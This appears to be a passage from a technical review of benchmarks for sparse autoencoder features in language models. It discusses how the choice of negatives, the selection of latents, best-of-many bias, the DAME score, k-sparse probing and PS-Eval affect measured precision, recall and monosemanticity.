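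In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Top-K autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured sensitivity, which is how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. For latents that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as they increased both the dictionary size and $k$, the number of latents that can fire at once. When they varied the two separately, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made little difference. They attribute this to latents that only just make the top $k$, which can lose their place when a paraphrase shifts the scores slightly. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

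The two studies reach different conclusions about the cause. In Tian and colleagues' results, sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with 1 million, and at a fixed size, it rose with the number of active latents. The tests differ in ways that might explain this. One uses new texts on the same subject, while the other uses paraphrases, where a latent for the word "purchase" should not fire if the paraphrase has "buy" instead. The latents that Huang and colleagues call rare are also common by most standards, since the typical feature in Paulo and colleagues' work fired in less than 0.01% of contexts.

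### Easy and hard negatives

A benchmark also needs negatives, which are texts without the concept, to show what else a feature fires on. Many tests draw negatives at random and use about as many negatives as positives, which can make precision look far better than it is.

In the opening example, the concept is present in 100 of 100,000 tokens. The feature fires on 80 of these and on 120 others, so its precision is 0.40. Suppose a test set instead has the 100 tokens with the concept and only 100 random tokens without it. The feature still fires on 80 of the tokens with the concept. Its false-alarm rate on the rest of the text is 120/99,900, or about 0.12%, so we would expect 0.12 false alarms among the 100 random tokens. The feature's precision on this test set is then 80/80.12, or about 0.999.

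The general formula makes the cause clear. If $\pi$ is the share of the test set that has the concept, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Raising $\pi$ from 0.001 to 0.5 increases precision from 0.40 to 0.999 and F1 from 0.53 to 0.89, although the feature is the same.

Measuring $r$ and $f$ on the balanced set and putting the real $\pi$ into the formula would not give a reliable precision, because 100 random negatives are far too few to measure $f$. Nearly nine in ten such test sets would contain no false alarms, and zero out of 100 is compatible with any false-alarm rate up to about 3%. At 3%, the feature's real precision would be below 0.03.

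Tests of labels usually use equal numbers of texts where the feature fires and where it is silent. This inflates recall instead. Of 100 random firings in the example, 40 have the concept, which gives the correct precision. But only 20 of the 99,800 silent tokens have the concept, so a random sample of 100 silent tokens will include about 0.02 with the concept on average. Measured recall is then 40/40.02, or more than 0.999, when the true value is 0.80.

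Hard negatives, which are texts that lack the concept but resemble texts that have it, make false alarms easier to find. For a "dog" feature, they might be passages about wolves and foxes. Suppose the 100,000 tokens include 400 about wolves and foxes, and all 120 false alarms are among them. Then 100 of these hard negatives will produce about 30 false alarms, while 100 random negatives would produce an average of 0.12. This result would also show that the feature is probably misnamed rather than polysemantic. If the feature doesn't fire on wolves and foxes, its false alarms are somewhere else, and hard negatives can't show where because they test only the confusions that somebody thought of. Finding a feature that fires on both dogs and phone numbers requires a large random sample or a check of the texts it fires on.

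*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects hard negatives automatically. For each latent, it uses up to 50 texts that activate the latent, taken from all four quarters of its activation range, and 50 random texts that don't. It also uses up to 50 hard negatives, which don't activate the latent but do activate another latent with a similar decoder direction. It reports the judge's AUROC separately for random and hard negatives, which is sensible because a combined score would depend on the ratio of the two.

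This method assumes that latents with similar decoder directions have related meanings. Zhang and Wang found some support for this in 95,206 pairs of latents, where pairs with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar labels (rank correlation 0.42). But two latents with similar directions may stand for the same concept. In that case, the "negative" text contains the concept, and a judge who predicts that the latent will fire loses a point even though the label describes the text correctly.

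### Natural text and text written to fit a label

Natural text contains concepts in realistic proportions, but it may include few examples of a rare concept. A language model can write as many examples as a test needs. The PRISM study tested its labels this way, and AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, also uses generated examples.

If a feature does not activate on text written to fit its label, either the feature or the label may be at fault. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases in which the label was the problem. Neuronpedia labels one feature as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate it, but texts written from a narrower label, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. A label about third-person singular verbs also failed for another feature, because that feature fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Someone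 with only the original labels might have concluded that both features were unreliable.

Tian and colleagues generate new texts from examples. In early experiments, they added an automatically generated label to the examples, and the new texts became less likely to activate the latent. They think some of the labels were too general and imprecise.

Text generated from a label also can't reveal a concept the label leaves out. If the latent for citations and Korean text is labeled "academic citations", a language model will write only citations, and the test will include no Korean. Generated examples can be repetitive. In Tian and colleagues' study, two generated texts for the same latent shared a run of at least two tokens 27.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for two natural examples, although long overlaps were uncommon in both. Finally, generated text can't be used to estimate a feature's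 precision in ordinary use, because the researcher decides how often the concept appears.

### Which features get tested

Researchers can rarely test a whole dictionary, and their rules for choosing features may exclude most of it. Tian and colleagues kept only latents that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their examples after the examples were shortened. This removed 79% of the latents in the dictionaries with 1 million latents. The remaining latents fire relatively often and don't depend on long stretches of context, so the study's 6% figure may not hold for the ones removed.

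An average over the tested features also gives each one equal weight, although some are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang measure this with dominance, which is a latent's share of the total activation on a token:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three latents fire on a token at strengths of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Averaging over tokens gives each latent's mean dominance. In the dictionaries that Zhang and Wang studied, which have about 4,000 to 128,000 latents each, the ten that fired most often typically accounted for 7.8% of all activation, and in some dictionaries for more than 30%.

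Their benchmark, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), works as follows:

1. Rank the latents by mean dominance, divide them into four equal groups, and sample 20 from each.
2. For each latent, show an explainer the 20 passages with the strongest activation and have it write a label of at most 15 words.
3. From the remaining passages, make a high group, a middle group and a low group by activation.
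4. Show a judge the label and one passage from each group, and have it rank the three by activation. Repeat this 20 times.

The score is the share of questions on which the judge gets the whole order right. Random guessing would succeed one time in six, or about 17%.

DAME also filters latents strictly, keeping only those that fire in at least 80 passages. With the typical settings, the benchmark scans 1,600 passages of 16 tokens each, so a latent must fire in at least 5% of them. Even its "least dominant" group therefore consists of fairly common latents.

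To compare DAME with other scores, Zhang and Wang made 80 synthetic features, each with a known rule for when it fires strongly, moderately or not at all. They wrote a correct label for each and a second label that swapped the strong and moderate cases. DAME gave the correct label a higher score for all 80 features. A method that predicts activation levels did so for 67, and methods that only predict whether a feature fires did so for at most 22. This confirms that DAME is sensitive to differences in strength. The result is unsurprising because both labels agree on when the feature fires, so a yes-or-no test provides little basis for telling them apart. The experiment doesn't test whether DAME can detect a feature that responds to two unrelated concepts.

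### Are the most dominant features worse?

Zhang and Wang ran DAME on more than 600 autoencoders. On average, the judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap varied between designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents:

| Design | Most dominant quarter (%) | Difference from the rest (points) |
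|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1 | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5 | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8 | +1.7 |

The overall difference of 2.3 points is statistically significant but small, less than half a question out of the 20 asked per latent. JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders show no significant effect. Zhang and Wang suggest that this is because these autoencoders' settings let too many latents fire at once. They also trained 105 autoencoders on artificial data with 128 known concepts, where they could better control how many latents fired. All 15 JumpReLU autoencoders trained on this data showed the deficit, which supports their explanation, but only 3 of the 15 Gated ones did.

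Part of the gap could have come from firing frequency. Dominant latents tend to fire more often, and when a latent fires often, the passages in DAME's high and middle groups rank close together and are hard to tell apart. But when Zhang and Wang compared latents with similar firing frequencies, a gap of about 2 points remained. There was also still a gap when the labels were longer.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. On six autoencoders, it ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points depending on which language models were used as explainer and judge. The effect may not extend to larger models. The dominant quarter did worse in 75% of the autoencoders tested for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. With no effect, the expected figure would be about 50%.

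The dominant latents also aren't necessarily polysemantic. DAME tests how well a label predicts how strongly a latent fires, and a latent can respond to a single concept at strengths that no short label explains. Zhang and Wang ran a yes-or-no test on two autoencoders where DAME had found gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, and the gaps disappeared. They see this as a reason to use DAME, but it could also mean that the labels predict when dominant latents fire as well as they do for other latents, and are worse only at predicting how strongly.

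The artificial data gives more direct evidence. Zhang and Wang measured how consistently a single known concept was present when a latent fired, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means always. The dominant quarter of latents averaged between 0.08 and 0.09, depending on dictionary size, and the rest between 0.10 and 0.11. The dominant latents did slightly worse, but both groups were so close to chance that the difference hardly matters.

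A plain average over latents probably slightly overstates how well labels describe the most active part of a dictionary. Reporting the most active latents separately takes little extra work and seems worth doing. However, latents can account for a large share of the activation without having a large effect on the model's output. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* chooses latents by their effect, testing the 100 whose removal does the most damage alongside 100 random ones. This method is probably better for anyone who plans to edit the model.

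### Feature sharding

Testing latents one at a time can also hide that several of them share a concept. Zhang and Wang describe one version of this problem, which they call feature sharding. Two latents have nearly the same decoder direction, so they make nearly the same change to the model's activations, but their encoders make them fire in different contexts. For example, one latent might respond to colour in descriptions of women and another to colour everywhere else. Each could have an accurate label and a high score, but neither would fire on every mention of colour.

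Zhang and Wang found two latents in an autoencoder for Pythia-160M that fire on different words but appear to have similar effects on the model's output. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then took prompts such as "His ultimate", where neither latent was active, and added each latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. Both additions raised the probability of "aim" as the next word by similar amounts.

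It is unclear how common sharding is. Among pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, but so did 80% of pairs with dissimilar directions, so separate firing is weak evidence of sharding by itself. Based on the contexts in which the latents fired, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently classified 15.8% of the similar pairs that fired separately as two varieties of one broader concept, compared with 3.3% of the dissimilar pairs. About half of the similar pairs had too little evidence to decide. In the typical autoencoder, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many near-duplicate directions as the average active latent.

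Some of these pairs are reasonable. In one, the first latent fires on "they" and the second on "he" and "she", which is an ordinary grammatical distinction. Each latent would deserve a good score on its own. But someone who wanted to suppress third-person pronouns and found only the first latent would leave "he" and "she" untouched.

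## How do benchmarks find the feature that matches a labelled concept?

Concept-first benchmarks search the dictionary for the latent that best separates labelled examples of a concept from other texts. Someone who wants to suppress third-person pronouns, for example, first needs a similar search to find the latents for them. Because the search covers many thousands of latents, the best one can separate the examples well by luck.

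### k-sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can draw on every number in the activations, so its success shows that the concept is in there somewhere, but no single unit has to stand for it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restricted the probe to $k$ neurons. Their method, k-sparse probing, works as follows in its simplest form:

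1. Collect a set of examples with the concept, $T_1$, and a set without it, $T_0$.
2. For each unit $i$, compute how much its average activation differs between the two sets:

$$D_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x \in T_1} f_i(x) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x \in T_0} f_i(x)\right|$$

3. Keep the $k$ units with the largest differences and train a logistic regression on them. It learns a weight $\beta_i$ for each unit and predicts the probability that the concept is present:

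$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i f_i(x))}}$$

4. Measure the accuracy or F1 of the predictions on new examples.
5. Repeat with smaller values of $k$, down to 1.

If the predictions are still good at $k = 1$, one unit is enough to detect the concept in this data. If they get worse as $k$ falls, detecting it takes several units. Gurnee and colleagues ran this test for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

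Step 2 is a shortcut, and it favours units with large activations. Suppose one unit averages 50 on the concept and 45 elsewhere, with a lot of overlap between the two sets of values, while another is always 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere. Step 2 picks the first unit, even though the second detects the concept perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues also tried slower methods, including one that provably finds the best small set among the units that pass a first filter.

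A poor result at $k = 1$ could have several explanations. The concept could be in superposition, with each of its neurons also responding to unrelated things. It could also be a union of narrower concepts, each with its own neurons. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, so no single neuron would detect athletes in general well. Or it could be a combination of concepts, such as "living female soccer player", which a model might represent with one neuron for being alive, one for gender and one for soccer. Only the first case involves polysemantic neurons, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show which case applies.

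Precision and recall help show whether a neuron is broader or narrower than the concept. In the largest Pythia model, the probe for passive verbs led to a neuron that fired on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions. The probe for verbs led to a neuron that fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

Even a near-perfect score at $k = 1$ is weak evidence that a neuron stands for a single concept. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fire on compound terms such as "prime factors" but not when either word appears in another pair. They found many that did this almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases that the test had not included.

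Another neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were so rare among the randomly sampled negatives that they hardly affected the score. Easy negatives had again inflated the score, and the neuron probably responded to a broader concept than its label.

Some neurons did remain specific to their concept on wider text. One fired almost only on French, and silencing it in the smallest model raised the prediction loss on French by 8% but barely changed it on other languages. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons are monosemantic, but say this is extremely hard to prove because a neuron could also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

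### SAEBench and sae-probes

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapts k-sparse probing to compare whole autoencoders. K-sparse probing is one of the suite's eight metrics. The others are feature absorption, automated interpretability, unlearning, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation, loss recovered (how well the model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations) and RAVEL (whether one attribute can be changed without affecting others).

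For sparse probing, the suite uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in a given language or a review is positive. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. The benchmark averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a text, picks the top $k$ latents by $D_i$, fits a logistic regression to them, and reports its accuracy on the test texts. Karvonen and colleagues use $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on $k = 1$.

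Averaging a feature's activations over a text's tokens works for concepts that describe the whole text, but it hides what in the text the feature responds to. Gurnee and colleagues point out that, after averaging, a feature for French nouns and a feature for French verbs both look like a feature for French.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 autoencoders. Sparse probing scores fell in a narrow range across designs, dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, so they did little to distinguish the autoencoders. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had described its own probe-based score as noisy, even with 61 tasks.

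All the autoencoders did beat a baseline that probes the model's raw activations $k$ numbers at a time, which scored 0.65 in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. This baseline is weak because its activations come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and Gurnee and colleagues explain that there is no reason to expect a single coordinate there to correspond to a concept.

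In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test, checking whether probes on latents could beat ordinary probes that use all of the activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, now a benchmark called sae-probes, with tasks ranging from recognising basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main results are for Gemma 2 9B. In contrast to SAEBench, their method reads the activations only at the last token of each text. They chose latents by $D_i$, mostly with $k$ = 16 or 128, and scored the probes by AUROC.

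For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data and then measured its performance on test data. They first chose among five kinds of ordinary probe, including logistic regression and a small neural network. When they added SAE probes to the options, they picked one on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no average gain when training data was scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some training labels were wrong. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

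In a direct comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes beat ordinary probes only 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text while the ordinary probes could use only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to use the whole text.

These results are better evidence of usefulness than of monosemanticity. Even a dictionary made up entirely of single-concept latents could do worse than an ordinary probe, because the probe is trained to fit the exact concept in the dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues say that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage. An ordinary probe is still a useful reference point, because if it detects a concept well and the best latent does not, the concept is in the activations but the dictionary has not captured it in a single latent.

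### Matching by best F1 or AUROC

Some benchmarks leave out the classifier and score each latent directly. For a concept $c$, they compute every latent's F1 or AUROC on the labelled examples and take the highest:

$$\text{match}(c) = \max_i \, \text{score}(i, c)$$

Averaging this score over the concepts gives a score for the dictionary. The method doesn't favour latents with large activations, because AUROC depends only on how a latent ranks the examples, and F1 depends only on which examples have activations above a threshold.

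In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used AUROC to score latents against a known list of concepts. They gave six models sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", so each concept was a word in a position, such as "actor" as the subject. Latents from ordinary Top-K autoencoders averaged between 73% and 98%, depending on the model. Latents from autoencoders trained with an extra loss that tied them to the listed concepts scored between 97% and 100%. The activations therefore contained the concepts, but ordinary training missed some of them.

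However, a latent can have high AUROC and poor precision here too. The subjects came from a list of 77 occupations, so each one appears in roughly one sentence in 77. A latent that fires on all the sentences with a given subject and on 12% of the others has a precision of only about 0.10, but its AUROC is 0.94, about the average for the Top-K autoencoder on Qwen3-8B.

F1 has a different problem when the test set is balanced. A latent that fires on every example has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Any dictionary that contains such a latent will score at least 0.67 on every concept.

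### The best of thousands

The highest score among many latents is biased upwards. Suppose a test set has $n_1$ examples with the concept and $n_0$ without it. The AUROC of a feature that has nothing to do with the concept will be 0.5 on average, but it will vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

With 50 examples of each kind, the scores of useless features average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.058. A single useless feature will rarely score above 0.62, but the best of 16,384 independent ones will score about 0.73, nearly four standard deviations above the average. The best of about a million will score around 0.77, so a larger dictionary looks better even if it has learned nothing.

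More data helps, since with 500 examples of each kind the best of 16,384 falls to about 0.57. Rare concepts make the problem worse. With 10 examples that have the concept and 990 that don't, the figure is about 0.84. (The calculation assumes that activations are never tied. A latent that is silent on most texts has many ties, which keep its AUROC closer to 0.5, so the bias in a sparse dictionary is smaller.)

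The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on one set of examples and score it on another. A useless latent that scored well on the first set by chance will score 0.5 on average on the second. SAEBench does this by choosing latents on its training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues use validation data to choose among methods for the same reason, and they warn that picking the best of many autoencoders by its test score could make autoencoders seem to beat ordinary probes when they don't.

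Testing a match on a second set of examples does not help if both sets share the same flaw. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task is to tell ChatGPT's text from human text. One latent had an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, but it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human texts were more likely to end in a space. In another dataset, the best latent for identifying headlines from the Obama administration had an AUROC of 0.78, but its label described strings of numbers.

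A latent can also track the right concept too narrowly. One latent identified sentences that mention a living room with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, because the latent fires on the English phrase but not on the French one.

Label errors can lower a good latent's score. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but had an AUROC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences where the latent did not match the label looked ungrammatical. Three language models relabelled 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority vote differed from the official label 25% of the time. On the sentences where the two differed, the latent matched the vote more often than an ordinary probe did.

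Even without such flaws, a high score on new examples doesn't show that training the dictionary achieved anything. A random direction in the activations may carry some real information about a concept, and among thousands of random directions, some will carry a fair amount. The remedy is to run the same search on a random dictionary with the same number of latents and the same sparsity, and subtract its score. One way to do this is to report the share of the possible improvement that the trained dictionary achieves:

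$$\frac{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{random}}}{1 - s_{\text{random}}}$$

If the trained dictionary scores 0.90 and the random one 0.75, the result is 0.15/0.25, or 0.60.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, used a related control for individual neurons in Pythia models. They took the ten neurons that sparse probing ranked as most monosemantic and measured how far each one's activation moved from its usual level when its concept was present. For comparison, they paired each of ten random neurons with the concept that moved its activation most. The probe-selected neurons still responded much more strongly. The control is sensible because the random neurons also benefit from a search, but the two searches were unequal. Each random neuron was matched to the best of a short list of concepts, while the probe selected the best neurons from all those available to it.

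### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

A good match shows that one latent detects the concept, but other latents might detect it equally well. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that also accounts for the rest of the dictionary. The score combines three measurements based on small decision trees, which classify texts by comparing one latent at a time to a threshold.

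The first is the accuracy $a_0$ of the best single latent. The second shows whether other latents can replace it. After removing the top $p$ latents, Härle and colleagues train a new tree, which has accuracy $a_{-p}$, and compute

$$\text{local} = 2\,(a_0 - a_{-p})$$

If the best latent was perfect and the rest do no better than a coin toss, this equals 1. The third measurement shows whether adding latents to the best one helps. If $a_i$ is the accuracy at the $i$-th step as the tree grows, then

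$$\text{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - a_0)$$

This equals 1 if the extra latents add nothing. The Feature Monosemanticity Score is the average over concepts of

$$a_0 \times \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}$$

Suppose the best latent has an accuracy of 0.95, the accuracy without it is 0.55, and adding more latents raises accuracy by 0.02 on average. Then the local term is 0.80 and the global term is 0.98. Their average is 0.89, so the score is 0.95 × 0.89, or about 0.85. If the dictionary also contains an exact duplicate of that latent, removing the original doesn't lower accuracy. The local term drops to 0 and the score to 0.47, although the latent is the same. The score therefore mixes monosemanticity and non-redundancy, which Zhang and Wang treat separately.

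The scale is also misleading at the bottom. If no latent carries any information about a concept that is present in half the texts, $a_0$ is 0.5, local is 0 and global is 1, which gives a score of 0.25. Härle and colleagues report an average of 0.27 for an ordinary autoencoder on three tasks (toxicity, Shakespearean style and private attributes). An autoencoder that had learned almost nothing about these concepts could score 0.27, but so could one with a fairly good best latent (0.70), an equally good substitute, and an average gain of 0.23 from further latents. Readers need the three measurements separately to tell these cases apart.

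Härle and colleagues also trained a guided autoencoder, which reserves certain latents for labelled concepts and penalises them during training if they don't match the labels. It scored 0.52 on average, with 0.62 for private attributes, 0.57 for Shakespearean style and 0.37 for toxicity. An improvement is to be expected, since the training rewarded much the same thing that the score measures. The low score for toxicity suggests that the concept was hard to confine to one latent even with labels.

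### The Jensen-Shannon separability score

As a formula, the separability score that Fereidouni and colleagues use to compare a unit's activation levels across $k$ concepts is

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(P_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of the unit's activations on texts about concept $i$, $M$ is the average of these distributions, and $H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

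For example, take two concepts, A and B, and a feature that is either on or off. It is on for half of A's texts and none of B's. Its entropy is 1 on A and 0 on B, so the average is 0.5. In the averaged distribution, the feature is on a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of about 0.811. The difference is about 0.311, and its square root is about 0.56. The feature is never on for the wrong concept, but it gets a middling score because it is off for half of A's texts, which it therefore can't distinguish from B's.

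Before using this score, Fereidouni and colleagues made a simpler comparison. They took the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept, then divided the number of units that appeared in every set by the number that appeared in at least one. For four parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, this overlap was about 38% among the model's own neurons, which they define as single coordinates of its activations, and 18% among the latents of an autoencoder with 16,000 latents. An autoencoder with 65,000 latents had less overlap on all five of their datasets.

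The separability scores support the same conclusion. The table gives the average score for the neurons and for four autoencoders on each dataset, including DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. The second column shows how often the average latent fires, calculated as L0 divided by dictionary size.

| Units | Average firing rate | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
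|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16k latents, L0 285 | 1.74% | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 16k latents, L0 116 | 0.71% | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65k latents, L0 197 | 0.30% | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| 65k latents, L0 93 | 0.14% | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Every autoencoder beats the neurons on every dataset, and the same is true for a second model, a version of DeepSeek-R1. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that autoencoders reduce polysemanticity and that sparser ones reduce it more.

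However, part of the improvement could come from a special rule. If a feature fires only on texts from a single concept, Fereidouni and colleagues give it a score of 1 without using the formula. The feature in the example above would get 1 instead of 0.56. A feature that fires on only 1% of A's texts and none of B's would also get 1, instead of 0.07. A feature that fires on only one text always gets 1, because each text has only one label. If there are four equally common concepts, a feature that fires on two random texts has a one in four chance of getting 1.

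Neurons are active on every text, so they can't benefit from this rule, while a sparse dictionary can have many latents that do. If the latents not covered by the rule averaged 0.405 on DBpedia, the same as neurons, the rule would have to cover about 46% of the latents to bring the average up to 0.680. That is a large share, so it seems unlikely that the rule explains the whole gap. But on all five datasets, the autoencoder whose latents fire least often has the highest score and the one whose latents fire most often has the lowest. We would expect this pattern if rare firing raised the average, but also if sparsity really did separate concepts, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

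Leaving out latents that rarely fire would be an easy way to check this. Fereidouni and colleagues exclude latents that fire on less than 10% of a concept's texts, but they describe this filter only for their experiments on removing concepts.

A unit with a high score may still be polysemantic. Fereidouni and colleagues examined three units with well-separated activations on AG News, a dataset of news stories in four categories. On a business story about Microsoft and Dell selling software to the Air Force, each unit's activation was within its usual range for business but shifted towards its range for science and technology. They describe this as consistent with polysemantic encoding.

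### Does separability help with removing a concept?

The concept-removal experiments are a more practical test. Fereidouni and colleagues altered the activations to make the model worse at recognising one concept, and measured the drop in accuracy on that concept minus the drop on the others. A larger difference means the removal was more selective.

Their own method estimates, for each activation $x$ of a unit, the probability $\pi(x)$ that it came from a text about the target concept, and multiplies the activation by $1 - \pi(x)$. This almost erases activations typical of the target alone and changes those common to many concepts very little. On DBpedia, the difference in accuracy with this method was 0.113 for neurons, 0.312 for the 16,000-latent autoencoder (L0 116) and 0.399 for the 65,000-latent one (L0 93). Across all datasets and autoencoders for Gemma, latents did better than neurons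 in 38 of 40 comparisons of the model's accuracy and confidence.

The latents lost their advantage when the most active units for a concept were set to zero, doing better in only 19 of the 40 comparisons. Zeroing the latents for one part of speech reduced accuracy on the others just as much. Many of the latents most active for a concept are evidently shared with other concepts, and removing the concept cleanly depends on treating their activation levels differently.

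Fereidouni and colleagues also found that separability predicts how selective the removal is. The correlation was 0.77 for methods that reduce activations selectively and 0.66 for setting them to zero. But these figures pool neurons with latents, and latents score higher on both measures. That difference alone would produce a correlation. Among the four Gemma autoencoders, the one with the highest separability also allowed the most selective removal on three of the five datasets, averaged over the selective methods. For parts of speech, the one with the lowest separability did best.

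## Does changing one thing at a time give a better test?

In ordinary text, a latent can match a concept's label well by activating on something that often appears with the concept, as the punctuation latent did with ChatGPT's text.

Suppose a test set has 500 biographies of nurses and 500 of professors, and 90% of the nurses but only 10% of the professors are women. A latent that fires on every woman's biography and on no man's has a precision and a recall of 0.90 for "nurse", although it responds only to gender. It would score about as well on new biographies from the same source, but if half the people in each profession were women, its precision and recall would both fall to 0.50.

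A stricter test varies the concept while holding fixed the other concepts that usually appear with it. Researchers either change the text and observe how the feature's activation changes, or change the feature and observe the effects downstream.

### Same word, different meaning

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a benchmark that holds a word fixed and changes its meaning. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences from the Word-in-Context dataset, and both sentences in a pair contain the same target word. The word has the same meaning in 556 of the pairs, as with an open space in a jungle and the space between someone's teeth, and different meanings in the other 556, as with the space between someone's teeth and the space that astronauts walk in.

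For each sentence, they find the latent that is most active at the target word. They then check whether it is the same latent in both sentences of the pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest latent | True positive | False positive |
| Different strongest latents | False negative | True negative |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs for which the strongest latent stays the same, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs for which it changes. The same-meaning pairs are a useful control because their sentences also differ in subject and wording. If the strongest latent changed with every new sentence, specificity would be high but recall would be very low.

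Minegishi and colleagues used PS-Eval to compare three autoencoder designs for GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers. They ranked ReLU first by F1, JumpReLU second and TopK third. JumpReLU sets a latent unit to zero unless its activation exceeds a threshold. The table gives layer 4 results for one setting of each design. The precision for ReLU follows from its recall and F1.

| Design | Average active latents | Precision | Recall | F1 |
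|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.762 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.001 | 729 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| TopK, k = 384 | 383 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.655 |

The lower half of this ranking comes from the weakness of F1 on balanced test sets. A dictionary whose strongest latent depended only on the word's spelling would have an F1 of 0.667, almost exactly JumpReLU's result. TopK separates meanings to some extent, since its precision and recall imply an accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for JumpReLU. In layer 6, the best TopK setting also had a higher F1 than either JumpReLU setting.

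ReLU had the highest F1 in both layers. Its lead over TopK in accuracy is less certain, because the table implies 0.72 for ReLU, but Minegishi and colleagues report 0.66 elsewhere for what appears to be the same setting.

The comparison also involves unusually dense autoencoders. One JumpReLU autoencoder had 831 latents active on average, more than the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's activation for each token. Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the usual range. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that designs which improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity don't necessarily separate meanings better. That may be true, but these results are weak evidence about the autoencoders people normally use.

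Dictionary size made a modest difference. In layer 4, accuracy rose from 0.60 with about 6,000 latents to 0.67 with about 49,000, and was 0.66 with twice that many.

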